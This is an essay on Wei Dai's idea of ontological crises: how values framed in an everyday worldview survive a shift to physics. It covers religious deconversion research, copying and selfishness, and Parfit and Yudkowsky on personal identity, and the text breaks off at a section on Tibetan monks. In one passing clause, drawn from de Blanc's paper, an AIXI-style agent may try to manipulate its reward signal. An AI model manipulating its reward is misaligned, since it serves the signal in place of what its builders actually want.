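# Wei Dai's "Ontological Crisis in Humans": how values survive a change of worldview

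## What did Wei Dai mean by an ontological crisis in humans?

An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new picture of the world in which its values, which refer to its old picture, have no clear meaning. Peter de Blanc used the phrase in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) for a problem in designing artificial agents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, argued that humans have the problem too. He made the argument in "Ontological Crisis in Humans", a short post published in December 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site for rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence. People care about themselves, other people and how much pain there is. None of these is among the basic contents of the world that physics describes, and Wei Dai claims that we have little idea how to restate our values in terms of what physics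 does describe.

### A robot that collects change

The post opens with a robot whose job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Like any planning agent, the robot has a model of the world, and the kinds of things that the model treats as existing make up its *ontology*. The robot's ontology contains everyday objects, which roughly follow high-school physics, and people and their pets, which follow some rudimentary psychology. All of these are *ontologically primitive*, meaning that the model treats them as basic and doesn't describe what they are made of. The robot's goal is a *utility function*, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. For example, a state with six coins in the jar might score 6, and a state with five coins might score 5.

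Then a prankster replaces the robot's model with a far more accurate one based on modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of household objects with properties such as shape and colour, but the new model produces a description of particles. The robot crashes with what programmers call a domain error, meaning that a function has received a kind of input for which it has no output. The coins are still around the house, and the new physics gives no reason to stop collecting them, but the robot cannot tell which arrangements of particles contain a coin.

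An ontological crisis occurs only when a change of model removes the kinds of things that the agent's values were about. Ordinary learning doesn't do this. If the robot learns that a coin has rolled under the sofa, it moves from one state of its old model to another, and its utility function assigns a number to both. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* describes the crisis as what an agent goes through when its model of reality changes, but this is too broad, because models change constantly without causing a crisis.

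De Blanc had posed the problem in general form the year before, while at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His agent begins with an ontology O₀ and a utility function U that assigns a real number to every state in O₀. The agent then comes to believe that a different ontology, O₁, is more accurate. U assigns no values to the states of O₁, so the agent cannot compare outcomes or make plans until it has a rule for translating U into a utility function over O₁. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to write down. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not include them.

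De Blanc also explained why a designer cannot easily avoid this situation. The designer could freeze the agent's ontology, but an agent that can never improve its model is not very powerful. The designer could instead define the goal purely in terms of the agent's percepts, its raw inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent, works like this and always tries to maximise the values arriving on a reward channel. De Blanc found that unsatisfactory because builders care about what the agent does to the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. He noted that humans and other animals rely on a similar sort of reinforcement, but only partly. If people cared only about their inputs, they could change their beliefs about physics as often as they liked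 and still want the same things.

The paper sketches an algorithm for translating values between very simple models. Near its end, de Blanc remarks that humans face ontological crises too. He wanted someone to find out which "cognitive algorithms" people use to get through them, since the answer might help in building agents that serve human values. Wei Dai took up the remark but was not sure that people have any such algorithms.

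### Self, Other People and Dumb Matter

Wei Dai came to ontological crises through two earlier puzzles. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a March 2011 post on pain as a moral disvalue and a November 2011 post on where selfish values come from. By the time he published "Ontological Crisis in Humans" on 18 December 2012, he had come to think that both puzzles might be instances of one problem.

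Wei Dai begins with the everyday picture of the world, in which we sort things into Self, Other People and what he calls Dumb Matter, and treat all of these as primitive. Our models divide cleanly along these lines, although the world itself does not, and our values seem to take their inputs from the models. He puts this in terms of utility functions, so far as people can be said to have them. This qualification does little to weaken the argument at this stage, because whatever in us ranks outcomes works on persons and what happens to them, and the difficulty arises from that.

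Wei Dai's first example is pain. In the everyday model, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person. He compares it to an XML tag, which programmers use to label a piece of data. Our values refer to that label. We would not know how to apply them to a list of particles with their positions and velocities, although on the physical picture such a list would describe the same event.

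Selfishness works in much the same way. A human can be selfish just by giving special treatment to the object marked "self" in their model of the world, without needing a theory of what that object is. An AI whose model consisted of microscopic particles would have no such mark. To be selfish, it would first have to inherit or learn a description of itself detailed enough to distinguish it from everything else.

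So human values are built like the robot's, but no prankster has taken our old world model away. Wei Dai writes that to face the crisis fully, we would have to rebuild our world model on actual physics and at the same time translate our utility functions so that they apply to the possible states of the new model. We have little idea how to do this. As far as he can tell, people in practice leave both their everyday ontology and their values alone, and add some rules of thumb that, in limited circumstances, use a formula from physics to improve a prediction.

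A nurse who steps behind a lead screen before an X-ray is a fair example, though not one of Wei Dai's. She relies on particle physics to predict that people who stand in the beam every day will fall ill more often. Because the prediction is about people and illness, she can judge it by her values much as her great-grandmother would have. She never needs to decide which movements of particles amount to suffering, or which amount to her. Wei Dai calls this arrangement "actually rather clever" because it lets people use new physics while putting off the hard questions indefinitely.

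This arrangement works as long as the physics yields an answer that can be used in the everyday model. At present it nearly always does, because each body has one mind, nobody can duplicate minds, and the boundaries between them are clear. Wei Dai expects the arrangement to break down in a future where many people have unusual mental architectures, run as huge numbers of copies on strange hardware, or merge into group minds without clear divisions between individuals. In such a world, someone could know every physical fact and still not know how many people there were or which of them they were, and no further formula would supply the missing input. One commenter on the post gave voting as an example. Someone who believes in weighing everybody's views equally must decide whether a person who makes many copies of himself gets that many votes, and how much weight to give two minds that have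 merged. The principle of equality doesn't settle these questions, because it rests on the assumption that minds cannot be copied or merged.

Wei Dai closes the post with two tentative, opposing thoughts. The first is that there may be no acceptable translation. Evolution, which is neither benevolent nor farsighted, put our world models together piecemeal. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, and perhaps no translation that starts from such a hodgepodge can be principled enough to satisfy them. In that case, and if other approaches to moral philosophy also fail, nihilism would be a legitimate response, and we "may not be able to do much better" than the robot. He grants that one could still call nihilistic feelings premature.

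Wei Dai's other, more hopeful thought was that if selfishness, pain and various other ethical puzzles are all instances of one general problem, one general method might settle many of them at once. The method would be an algorithm that lets an agent move from any ontology to any other with its values intact. He offered this as a possible alternative to working on each puzzle directly, and said he was not claiming it was the right way to understand one's real preferences. He also looked for a human precedent but did not find a convincing one. LessWrong gives loss of faith in God as a clear example, but to him it seemed a mild case, if it was one at all.

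### Is anyone in crisis now?

Several readers could not see what the crisis was supposed to be. One said he had no trouble eating apples after learning that they are made of atoms, and asked whether Wei Dai was facing a crisis of his own. Wei Dai replied that he was not, and that the post was part of his long-standing interest in moral philosophy. Another reader wrote that a crisis would mean a serious problem, but he did not find applying morality a daily struggle. He asked Wei Dai to name a serious problem of this kind in the world today.

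Wei Dai responded by asking when a fetus or a baby becomes capable of feeling pain that matters morally, and raised the same question about animals. The reader replied that a fetus comes to matter gradually, somewhere between being a blob of cells and being a fully formed baby. He disapproved of torturing animals for fun but accepted using them for food and medical testing. He saw no crisis in either case and did not see many other people having one.

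Wei Dai replied that he had described a problem that people mostly do not have to deal with right away but will eventually. He asked whether the reader disagreed with the substance or only with the word "crisis", which Wei Dai had taken from de Blanc. The reader allowed that it might be only the word. He could agree that a superintelligence with a million copies of itself would one day have trouble with its ethics, but he thought it a little cheeky to prescribe solutions for a being cleverer than himself that might never exist.

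The critic is largely right about the present day, and Wei Dai had conceded as much in the post when he praised the way people now get by. But the examples are better than the critic allowed. In the everyday model, a thing either is a person with a pain label or is not, while biology describes a long, gradual development with no obvious point at which to attach the label. Using a sliding scale already involves some translation between the two models, and the critic gave no principle for how steep the slope should be. When another commenter asked him at what month of gestation the suffering of a hundred fetuses would equal that of one newborn, he asked how many people had ever needed that calculation. Surely few have, though anyone deciding about a pregnancy has to settle some rougher version of it.

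This problem differs somewhat from ordinary vagueness, such as the question of how many grains make a heap. Someone in the same discussion explained the difference while arguing over whether "apple" has an exact physical definition. If an apple carved out of marble is on the table, we can say that it doesn't matter whether we call it an apple. We can't say the same about pain, because the amount of pain is part of what we are trying to decide about.

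### Two wider problems

Wei Dai drafted a companion piece but left it unpublished for six years. It came out around the start of 2019 as *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*. It suggests that humans are in a worse position than the robot, because before the prank the robot at least had a utility function that worked everywhere in its own world.

Wei Dai argues that human values have gaps even in their home ontology, the everyday model of the world. He calls this the Partial Utility Function Problem. For some states of that model, his own utility function returns "I don't know". This happens when the number of people becomes large enough, as in a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that compares the torture of one person with specks of dust in the eyes of 3^^^3 people. (This number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more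 than seven trillion levels high.) The thought experiment involves only people, pain and dust, which are all part of the everyday model.

These gaps affect more than the strange cases where they occur. The standard way to evaluate an action is by its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the utility of any outcome with a nonzero probability is undefined, the whole sum is undefined. Wei Dai adds that even this is a simplification, because outside the region where our values give sensible answers, they may return what is essentially a random number instead of "I don't know". Unlike a crash, which would at least alert the owner, an arbitrary number looks like any other, so the agent acts on it. A perfect translation of our values into physics wouldn't help, because it would preserve both the gaps and the arbitrary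 numbers.

"The Decision Theory Upgrade Problem" takes up a doubt that Wei Dai had set aside in 2012, about whether people have utility functions at all. A decision theory is a rule for getting from beliefs and values to actions, and he suggests that humans may use a mixture of several. Some of our behaviour comes from reinforcement, in which we repeat what has been rewarded, and some from predicting consequences with a rough model of the world. We also adopt roles, such as "environmentalist" or "academic", and do what fits them, and we have virtues and moral rules. Someone might decide to replace some of these with a more rational procedure. Wei Dai's example of an advanced one is updateless decision theory, which he introduced in 2009 and in which an agent chooses a whole policy for responding to evidence instead of judging each act as it comes up. The values contained in the old habits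 and roles would then have to be carried over into the new procedure, and they may never have had the form of a utility function. He notes that the ontological crisis could be seen as a special case of this more general problem.

The milder version is more worrying because people often attempt it. Someone may just want to be a bit more consequentialist, judging actions more by their results. Wei Dai was not sure it is safe to assume that the part of the mind that weighs consequences already holds one's real values, so that nothing needs moving. Suppose a doctor has never repeated what her patients tell her, because doctors don't do that. If she listed the outcomes she wants in the world, confidentiality might well not be among them, and if she became a thorough consequentialist, she could lose that value without noticing she had ever held it.

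One reader of *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* went further than its author and said that the assumption is almost always wrong and makes people lose important values, and that this is common in the circles around LessWrong. Another thought the danger arose only when people judged actions by the states of the world they lead to. If people judged whole histories instead, a broken confidence would be part of the history and could count against it, and he asked what value such a scheme could fail to capture. The new format can therefore represent the doctor's value, though she might still forget to include it.

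Another commenter asked why the upgrade should be a problem. An agent presumably uses its current decision theory to judge that theory inadequate, so why wouldn't the same theory also show what should replace it? This is a fair question for an agent with a single decision theory. But in a person with a mixture of them, the judgment that roles and rules are irrational probably comes from the part that calculates consequences, and that part may never have had access to what the roles and rules were protecting.

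## Is losing faith in God such a crisis, and do people's values survive it?

The LessWrong wiki counts loss of faith in God as an ontological crisis because a believer's goals come from a very specific view of life, and losing that view makes them obsolete or even nonsensical. The wiki calls this a deep crisis, in which the person has to reconstruct a set of preferences. Wei Dai had doubts about counting it as an ontological crisis, because removing God from the everyday picture leaves selves, other people and matter in place. He treated the godless picture as a special case of the religious one, in which the number of gods is zero.

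### If God came before everything else

A commenter on Wei Dai's post replied that how much changes when a believer loses faith depends on the place God had in their values. The commenter imagined a believer who ranks outcomes first by how much they displease God and uses everything else, including human suffering, only to break ties. Ties almost never happen, since any two actions will differ at least slightly in their chance of displeasing God. In practice, such a person can ignore everything else, except where God cares about it. After losing faith, they have only those other concerns to guide their decisions. The commenter also imagined a believer who derives every duty from the single axiom that we ought to do what God wants, and who therefore has no axiom left after losing faith.

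Either loss could badly disrupt a person's life, but neither is quite what happened to the robot. In a world without gods, God's displeasure is zero in every possible state. For the believer with the strict ranking, all states therefore tie, and the old tie-breakers decide. This person may be badly out of practice at weighing one earthly good against another, but still has values that apply. The believer with the single axiom is worse off, because this person has no tie-breakers. Even so, the axiom clearly implies that nobody in the new world has any duties, whereas the robot couldn't draw any conclusion from its values.

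Wei Dai doubted that believers of either kind exist. Religious people often break what they take to be God's commands, which would be odd if avoiding God's displeasure mattered more to them than anything else. He suspected that people profess the single axiom mainly to signal something about themselves, and that pleasing God is really one consideration among many. When the axiom fails, they can drop it and go on "doing what they were doing all along". He added that people can't do this in the crises he was worried about, because what they were doing all along depends on the old ontology.

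The point about broken commandments is weaker than it looks, because people can act against their own priorities. Many smokers want to live more than they want to smoke. A believer who sins and repents may likewise rank their values strictly but lack the will to follow that ranking. It is more plausible that people have other values to fall back on, and the evidence on people who leave religion is relevant to this.

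Wei Dai also argued that someone who really had the strict ranking would go on acting as if God existed. A reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability never reduces the probability of God's existence to zero. If that probability is *p*, and one action would displease God by an amount *d* more than another, the expected difference is *p* × *d*. This shrinks as *p* falls but never reaches zero, and under a strict ranking any difference decides the choice. A believer with this ranking should therefore keep every religious fast even if their confidence fell from 99 per cent to one in a billion.

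That follows if there is only one possible God, whose wishes are known. But it is hard to see why someone so doubtful should give all the remaining probability to the God of their childhood. Some of it might go to a god who dislikes fasting, and under a strict ranking the slightest imbalance between possible gods would decide what the person should do.

Few former believers seem to keep praying in case God exists. Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, surveyed 404 adults in Belgium and scored them from 1 to 7 on how important God and religion were to them and how often they prayed. Believers with a religious upbringing averaged 4.99. People with the same upbringing who no longer believed averaged 1.57, close to the 1.32 of unbelievers raised without religion. This is evidence against Wei Dai's prediction about strict believers only if the sample included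 some, and his main claim was that hardly any exist.

Another commenter thought losing God should be harder than the cases that worried Wei Dai. If something we value is real but made of smaller parts, the value can still attach to those parts. God, if unreal, isn't made of anything, yet people manage to live with the discovery, so the commenter asked why pain should be harder. Wei Dai replied by asking whether anyone had ever fully reduced anything to its parts, even an apple. They seem to have had different difficulties in mind. Losing God is the greater loss, but a former believer knows exactly what is gone, whereas someone trying to find pain among the particles can't say where it is, even though it still exists.

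### Despair, a substitute, or going back

Yudkowsky took the believer in the single axiom more seriously in *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He considers someone who holds that goodness is whatever God wants, and who then realises that there is no God. This person can despair, or look for the nearest thing to a God and attach the old theory to that. They can also give up the theory, go back to the feelings that came before it, and connect those feelings to the world as they now understand it. The commenter who objected to Wei Dai had offered a different substitute, which was doing what God would want if God existed. He thought this no more incoherent than taking any other fictional character as a role model.

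Yudkowsky prefers going back. In his example, someone loves warmth, believes the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, and concludes that caloric is what's good. When scientists find no such fluid, this person could look for the most similar thing in nature, perhaps electricity. But they valued caloric only because they were wrong about warmth, and they still love warmth. Logic alone doesn't compel the choice, because someone who had settled completely into despair or a substitute would have no wish to leave it. Yudkowsky is appealing to a person who is still confused, and who will probably find going back the most attractive of the three.

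People who lose faith can return to earlier moral feelings only if they had some. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who are born feeling that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they learn that she isn't omniscient, they have no earlier feelings to return to. They might decide to obey queens who know a lot, or try to build a superintelligent one. Humans are not born with a theory of divine command, but a child who learns about God and about right and wrong in the same years may not have many moral feelings from before they believed in God.

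People who lose their faith also risk discarding too much. Yudkowsky gives the example of the belief that all sapient beings should have rights, which isn't innate. People may have reached it partly through the belief that God created all souls equal, and he notes that Christian theology helped produce the opposition to slavery. A former believer who discarded every conclusion that depended on God could lose this belief too.

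The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already raised a harder problem for anyone who wants to return to their earlier moral feelings. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) she distinguished two uses of "ought". When we say a machine ought to be oiled, we mean that it will run badly without oil. When we say a person morally ought to do something, we speak as if a court had passed a verdict. Anscombe traced this second use to belief in a divine lawgiver, which Christianity had spread through Europe. She argued that when people gave up the lawgiver, they kept the word and its air of authority, although it no longer made sense. She compared it to the word "criminal" remaining in use after criminal law and courts had been abolished and forgotten. Anscombe was a Catholic and still believed in the lawgiver. She pointed out that Aristotle had managed without the moral "ought", and she advised philosophers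 who didn't believe in a lawgiver to give it up too, if they could, and to call actions unjust or untruthful instead.

If Anscombe is right, Wei Dai's former believers go on as before, but their feeling that some acts are simply forbidden made sense only within the worldview they have left. Most people would then have gone through an ontological crisis without noticing. This would also be a problem for Yudkowsky, because the feeling of being bound would be a product of the religious theory, and he could not count it among the feelings that came before the theory. However, her case depends on the history. If people whose traditions never included a divine lawgiver have the same sense of binding duty, it must have some other source. Her proposal also preserves much of morality, since people can treat one another unjustly or dishonestly whether or not there is a God.

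### People who have left religion

The psychologists Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021) reported in *Religious residue* that former believers differ both from people who still have a religion and from people who never had one. Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. Young (2020) explains in *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* that religious people rated their own helpfulness highest and the never religious rated theirs lowest, with former believers in between.

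The researchers then gave 1,626 people from the same countries a chance to donate some of their participation payment to Save the Children. Former believers donated less than religious people but more than the never religious. Only the currently religious were more willing to give up time for an extra survey. Young notes that the researchers had first asked everyone about their religion, which may have nudged those with a religious past towards generosity.

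*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports the same descending order, in samples of 312 and 957 people, for how much they cared about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Two of the researchers mention in The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion* that fairness was an exception, with former believers endorsing it about as strongly as believers did.

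These comparisons, like the Belgian survey, look at different people at one time. In that survey, Saroglou and colleagues measured benevolence on a six-point scale and found averages of 5.31 for believers, 5.23 for former believers and 5.12 for unbelievers raised without religion. The gap between former believers and those raised without religion is about 0.15 of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap almost completely. For tradition the averages were 3.66, 2.36 and 2.25, which puts former believers about 1.4 standard deviations below believers and close to people who were never religious. After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers still found a weak link between a religious upbringing and benevolence, while the value people placed on tradition was linked to current belief. They had recruited through acquaintances, and most of the participants were women.

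Young Americans show nearly the reverse. In *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021) used surveys that followed the same people from adolescence into their twenties. Those who left religion still valued tradition, conformity and security more than people who had never had a religion. They also scored higher on benevolence, but that difference was not statistically significant. The Belgian and American results may differ partly because the studies defined leaving religion differently. The Belgians had stopped believing in God, whereas the Americans had stopped identifying with a religion, and some may still have believed.

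Studies that follow people over time also show that many leavers were different before they left. Hui, Lau and colleagues, in *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*, tracked 932 Chinese Christians for about a year, during which 52 stopped calling themselves Christian. Each extra point on the scale for self-direction, meaning valuing independent thought and action, cut the odds of staying to about a third. An extra point for power, meaning valuing status and control over others, roughly halved them. Hui's team later studied 188 leavers over three years, and Jarrett (2018), in *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?*, reports that these leavers had valued benevolence, tradition and conformity less from the start. Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, found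 that people who left their religion in Germany and the United States had been less religious about eight years beforehand.

If half-committed people are the ones who leave religion, former believers will score between the devout and the never religious both before and after leaving, so their middle position is not evidence that values survive a loss of faith. Guthrie and Van Tongeren (2026), in *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion*, asked Americans who had left religion about their past, and only 20 per cent remembered having been deeply committed. Across their 1,304 participants, they found no significant differences in cooperative values between religious people, former believers and the never religious. *Religious Pro-Sociality*, an experiment in which 766 Spaniards played games for money, likewise found no difference between two groups of non-religious people, and took this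 as evidence against the idea that parents pass on their values.

Some attitudes seem to change when people lose their faith. Van Tongeren, Hardy and colleagues combined data on 11,017 people for *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) and found that former believers were more liberal than religious people. Petrova (2025) reports in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* that, in the part of the research that followed 1,857 adolescents and young adults, people tended to leave religion before their politics shifted. Moral concerns may change more slowly. A four-wave survey of 2,071 young people in *Religious Identity and Morality* suggests that religion's remaining influence on people who leave it fades over time.

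We would expect values to fade slowly if habit and old friends were keeping them in place, but also if people had always cared about others for their own sake and were gradually picking up new opinions from new company. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody can randomly assign people to lose their faith, and a questionnaire about what people value doesn't show why they value it.

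The deep crisis described in the wiki does happen to some people. Jarrett writes that in Hui's three-year study, depression and anxiety rose in about half of the leavers and fell in the other half, compared with those who stayed. *Health trajectories of individuals who quit active religious attendance* (Jokela and Laakasuo, 2023) followed 6,592 Americans who had stopped going to services regularly, and found that neither their health nor their psychological wellbeing took a turn for the worse over ten years. Most leavers evidently still have values they can live by, as Wei Dai supposed. But the objection to him concerned believers for whom God came before everything, and these samples probably contain few of them.

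### What would count as coming through?

When Wei Dai asked for examples of people who had successfully navigated an ontological crisis, one commenter asked how he defined "successfully" and gave the example of free will. Many people's sense of morality assumes a will that stands outside physics. When shown evidence that humans are physical systems, some people deny that we are. Others revise the concept so that a physical system can have free will, and others conclude that free will doesn't exist and the idea was confused from the beginning. The commenter couldn't say which of these reactions was the successful one. People naturally call whichever reaction matches their own a success. Society splits into camps that argue until one eventually wins for sociological reasons.

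Denying the physics is the easiest option to rule out, because people who deny it keep their values by refusing to change their worldview. Choosing between revising the idea of free will and dropping it is much harder, because people on both sides can agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame.

Another reader of the post offered himself as an example of success. He had been depressed for about two weeks after ceasing to believe that the universe has a meaning. Then he decided that he cared about things simply because he was built to care, and found that he loved life more than before. Wei Dai's standard for an ontological crisis was stricter. He asked a commenter who had changed his whole view of what "reality" means whether the domain of his utility function had changed, from what to what, and how he had obtained the new one. The man who recovered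 from his depression might well answer that he still cared about the same things, in which case he had not been through an ontological crisis by this standard.

In Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky suggests a different test, which is to imagine someone who grew up knowing the truth and was never told to panic about it. A good account of moral responsibility should look like something this person would quietly take for granted. If there is no God, the surveyed group closest to this person is people raised without religion. A former believer whose values drift towards theirs would then be getting through the crisis, and whatever remained of the old religion would show that the process wasn't finished. Anyone who thinks that getting through the crisis means keeping one's values would see the same drift as a gradual failure.

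## What becomes of caring about oneself if people can be copied and worlds can branch?

Selfishness was one of the two puzzles that led Wei Dai to think about ontological crises. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) he asked how people can care more about themselves than about others, given that nobody is born with a description of themselves in their brain. A commenter saw no mystery, because we feel only our own pleasures and pains and so tend to be concerned only with those. Wei Dai replied that this was the first of three designs for a selfish agent in his post, and that it leads to problems he didn't know how to solve.

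An agent of the first design judges outcomes by its own perceptions, as AIXI does with its reward channel. An agent of the second design has fixed values about the world, in which its builders include a description of the agent detailed enough to pick it out. Humans can't have started out like that. An agent of the third design begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Wei Dai found it plausible that humans follow the first or third design, or once did.

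Copying shows what is wrong with the first design. A comment under the post describes an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist gives both future copies equal weight, the first option is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 and the second is worth ½ × 2 = 1, so the egoist wants the chooser to be generous. But the chooser will also be an egoist and will never feel the other copy's pleasure, so it will compare 1 with 0 and keep the 1. The egoist can foresee this, and would want to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

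The third design has the same fault, because the chooser stops caring about the other copy once it observes which copy it is. The second design avoids this fault if the agent's description of itself fits both copies equally well, because the chooser will then give the other copy the 2 units. Most people would hesitate to call that selfishness, since it means giving up a pleasure for someone in another body.

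Wei Dai expected that an AI of the third design would freeze its current values. A person might instead decide that letting observations change their values had been a mistake, and undo the changes. Someone who undid all of them, back to before their first observation, would no longer be selfish. He didn't know whether we should freeze our selfish values, rewind them or leave them as they are.

Copying would cause trouble for fair-minded people too. Suppose a village of 100 people is about to vote on a new road, and the night before, one villager makes 100 copies of herself. If every copy votes, she and her copies have 101 votes to the other villagers' 99. If they all share her one vote, the result is fair that day, but twenty years later 101 people with different jobs, friends and opinions will still be sharing it. The village could give copies their own votes once they had grown different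 enough, but someone would have to decide how different is enough. The commenter who raised the voting problem under Wei Dai's 2012 post thought it might arise even before people can be copied. Anyone who regards the alternate personalities in dissociative identity disorder as genuine entities can already ask whether to count their wishes separately.

### The teleporter

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a scanner on Earth destroys someone's body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then uses the data to build an exact replica out of new matter. The person who wakes up there remembers pressing the button that started the scan. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, because they think connected memories, character and intentions make someone the same person (psychological continuity). Others think the traveller has died, because they think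 being the same person requires the same persisting body or matter (physical continuity).

Yudkowsky argued in *Timeless Identity* that quantum physics removes one reason to fear the machine, that the replica is made of different atoms. He had already written in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* that there is no such thing as a different particle of the same kind. The evidence comes from how physicists calculate probabilities. Suppose two electrons start at A and B, and later one is found at C and one at D. Either the electron from A went to C and the one from B went to D, or the reverse. Each possibility has a number called an amplitude, and squaring the size of an amplitude gives a probability. If these were two different outcomes, physicists would square first and then add, so two amplitudes of ¼ would give 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. For electrons with the same spin, they have to subtract one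 amplitude from the other before squaring, which here gives zero. Possibilities can cancel like this only if they end in exactly the same state, so there is no fact about which electron is now at C.

Yudkowsky concluded that being made of different atoms doesn't make the person on Mars a mere copy. If the scanner had left the body on Earth intact, there would be "two originals". Parfit had also imagined surgeons replacing 1, 50 or 99 per cent of someone's cells with exact duplicates, and had argued that in the middle cases it is an empty question whether the patient survives. Yudkowsky thought the patient could answer it easily: "I will live; nothing happened." He guessed that the pattern of a person's synapses, and the causal chain from each brain state to the next, connect their past and future. He believed that freezing a brain and rebuilding it fifty years later could preserve both as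 well as a night's sleep does, so he urged his readers to sign up for cryonics.

### Would the same reasoning discard pain?

Wei Dai published *Beware Selective Nihilism* on 20 December 2012, two days after "Ontological Crisis in Humans". He accused Yudkowsky of selective nihilism, which means giving up one value because its object isn't part of fundamental physics while keeping other values that have the same problem. Wei Dai thought that people naturally value both physical and mental continuity. A typical person doesn't want to step into a teleporter, but also doesn't want a gradual, unbroken process to turn them into someone with a very different mind. He argued that if we should stop valuing physical continuity because it isn't part of fundamental physics, we should stop valuing pain and happiness too. In all three cases, people agree about everyday examples but can't fully explain their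 judgments, and they will probably never find a simple definition in terms of physics.

Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity. He had found that the idea of persisting particles was nonsense, and had tried to base his concern on causal continuity or the continuity of a pattern instead. He also thought that values were only part of the problem, because he needed to know whether to expect the next moment or nothing at all when he stepped into a transporter. He admitted that he was confused about this. When Wei Dai suggested thinking about other people in the transporter, Yudkowsky said that he cared about what they would see happen to themselves. Wei Dai answered that this depends on how we define a person, much as whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound depends on how we define a sound. We expect the question to have one objective answer because our everyday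 models treat people as basic, but it may not have one.

Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, offered a better defence of Yudkowsky. He wrote that a thing needn't be fundamental, only reducible to physics. Pain might reduce to some physical process, whereas some talk of physical continuity doesn't refer to anything. Someone could then consistently stop caring about continuity and still care about pain. Wei Dai answered that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one account of physical continuity, the one based on persisting particles, and had dropped the value without asking whether another account might work.

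Another possibility is that a body persists the way a candle flame does. The flame's molecules change from one minute to the next, but we can still tell a flame that has burned all evening from one that was blown out and relit. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suspected that viewers accept the transporter in *Star Trek* because it looks like instantaneous movement. He thought they would react very differently if it slowly burned the traveller to ashes and grew a new one in a vat. Their horror would have little to do with which atoms made up the new body.

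Another commenter pointed out that a hot iron hurts whatever you believe about physics, whereas you would feel nothing if someone gradually replaced the atoms in your hand. This difference makes it much harder to stop caring about pain than about physical continuity. It doesn't show that physical continuity is worthless, because people care about many things whose loss they might never feel, such as whether their friends are honest with them.

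Wei Dai advised keeping all our apparent values until we know how to deal with ontological crises in general. If we discard a value by mistake and live without it for long enough, we may never recover it. But keeping a value can also have irreversible consequences. If Yudkowsky is right about cryonics, someone who turns it down out of concern for physical continuity will die because of a mistake about physics. Wei Dai's advice doesn't require anyone to turn it down, though, since a person can value physical continuity and still prefer waking up in a rebuilt body to not waking up.

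### Parfit and the unimportance of identity

In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit reached a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's without any quantum physics. He argued that being the same person just consists in physical and psychological continuity. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves, so identity can't be what matters. In his comparison, someone who already knows about the trees on a hill learns only what to call them when told that they are a copse. Likewise, once we know everything about the continuities between a patient and the person who wakes up after an operation, whether they are the same person is only a question about words. Parfit thought that most of what matters in survival is psychological continuity and the direct connections, such as memories, that make it up.

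The philosopher Mark Johnston had made an objection very like Wei Dai's. He argued that if everything consists in facts about particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, Parfit's argument implies that nothing matters. Parfit replied that his argument applies only where the connection between the facts is partly conceptual. Anyone who knows about the trees and understands the word "copse" can work out that there is a copse. But someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved, and understood all our concepts, still couldn't work out everything important about that person. Parfit also says that if a strange creature wriggles after an injury, it can't be a merely verbal question whether it is in great pain or feels nothing.

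Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, thinks that this reply fails. Parfit said that good evidence of reincarnation would count against his view of persons, so the view rests partly on evidence, not just on concepts. Drawing on the philosopher Mark Siderits, Hidalgo instead defends a Buddhist version, in which wholes made of parts, including persons, are useful fictions. The painfulness of an experience has no parts and belongs to ultimate reality, so pain matters even though persons, strictly speaking, don't exist. This would justify treating pain and identity differently, but only by adding painfulness to the basic contents of the world, and the physics that Wei Dai's problem starts from doesn't include it.

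Parfit's view also leaves the egoist's problem with copies partly unsolved. Before the copying, the egoist is psychologically continuous with both future people, and so has reason to care about both. Afterwards, the chooser's experiences continue in only one of them, so the chooser still has a special reason to keep the 1 unit. But Parfit reported that his view had made him care less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. The chooser would need only some of that change, because anyone who cares about the other copy more than half as much as about themselves will give it the 2 units.

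### Tibetan monks and the fear of death

Parfit said he had felt trapped in a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind about identity. Buddhist teachers have long promised something similar to people who realise there is no lasting self. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea with Tibetan monks and nuns in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans.

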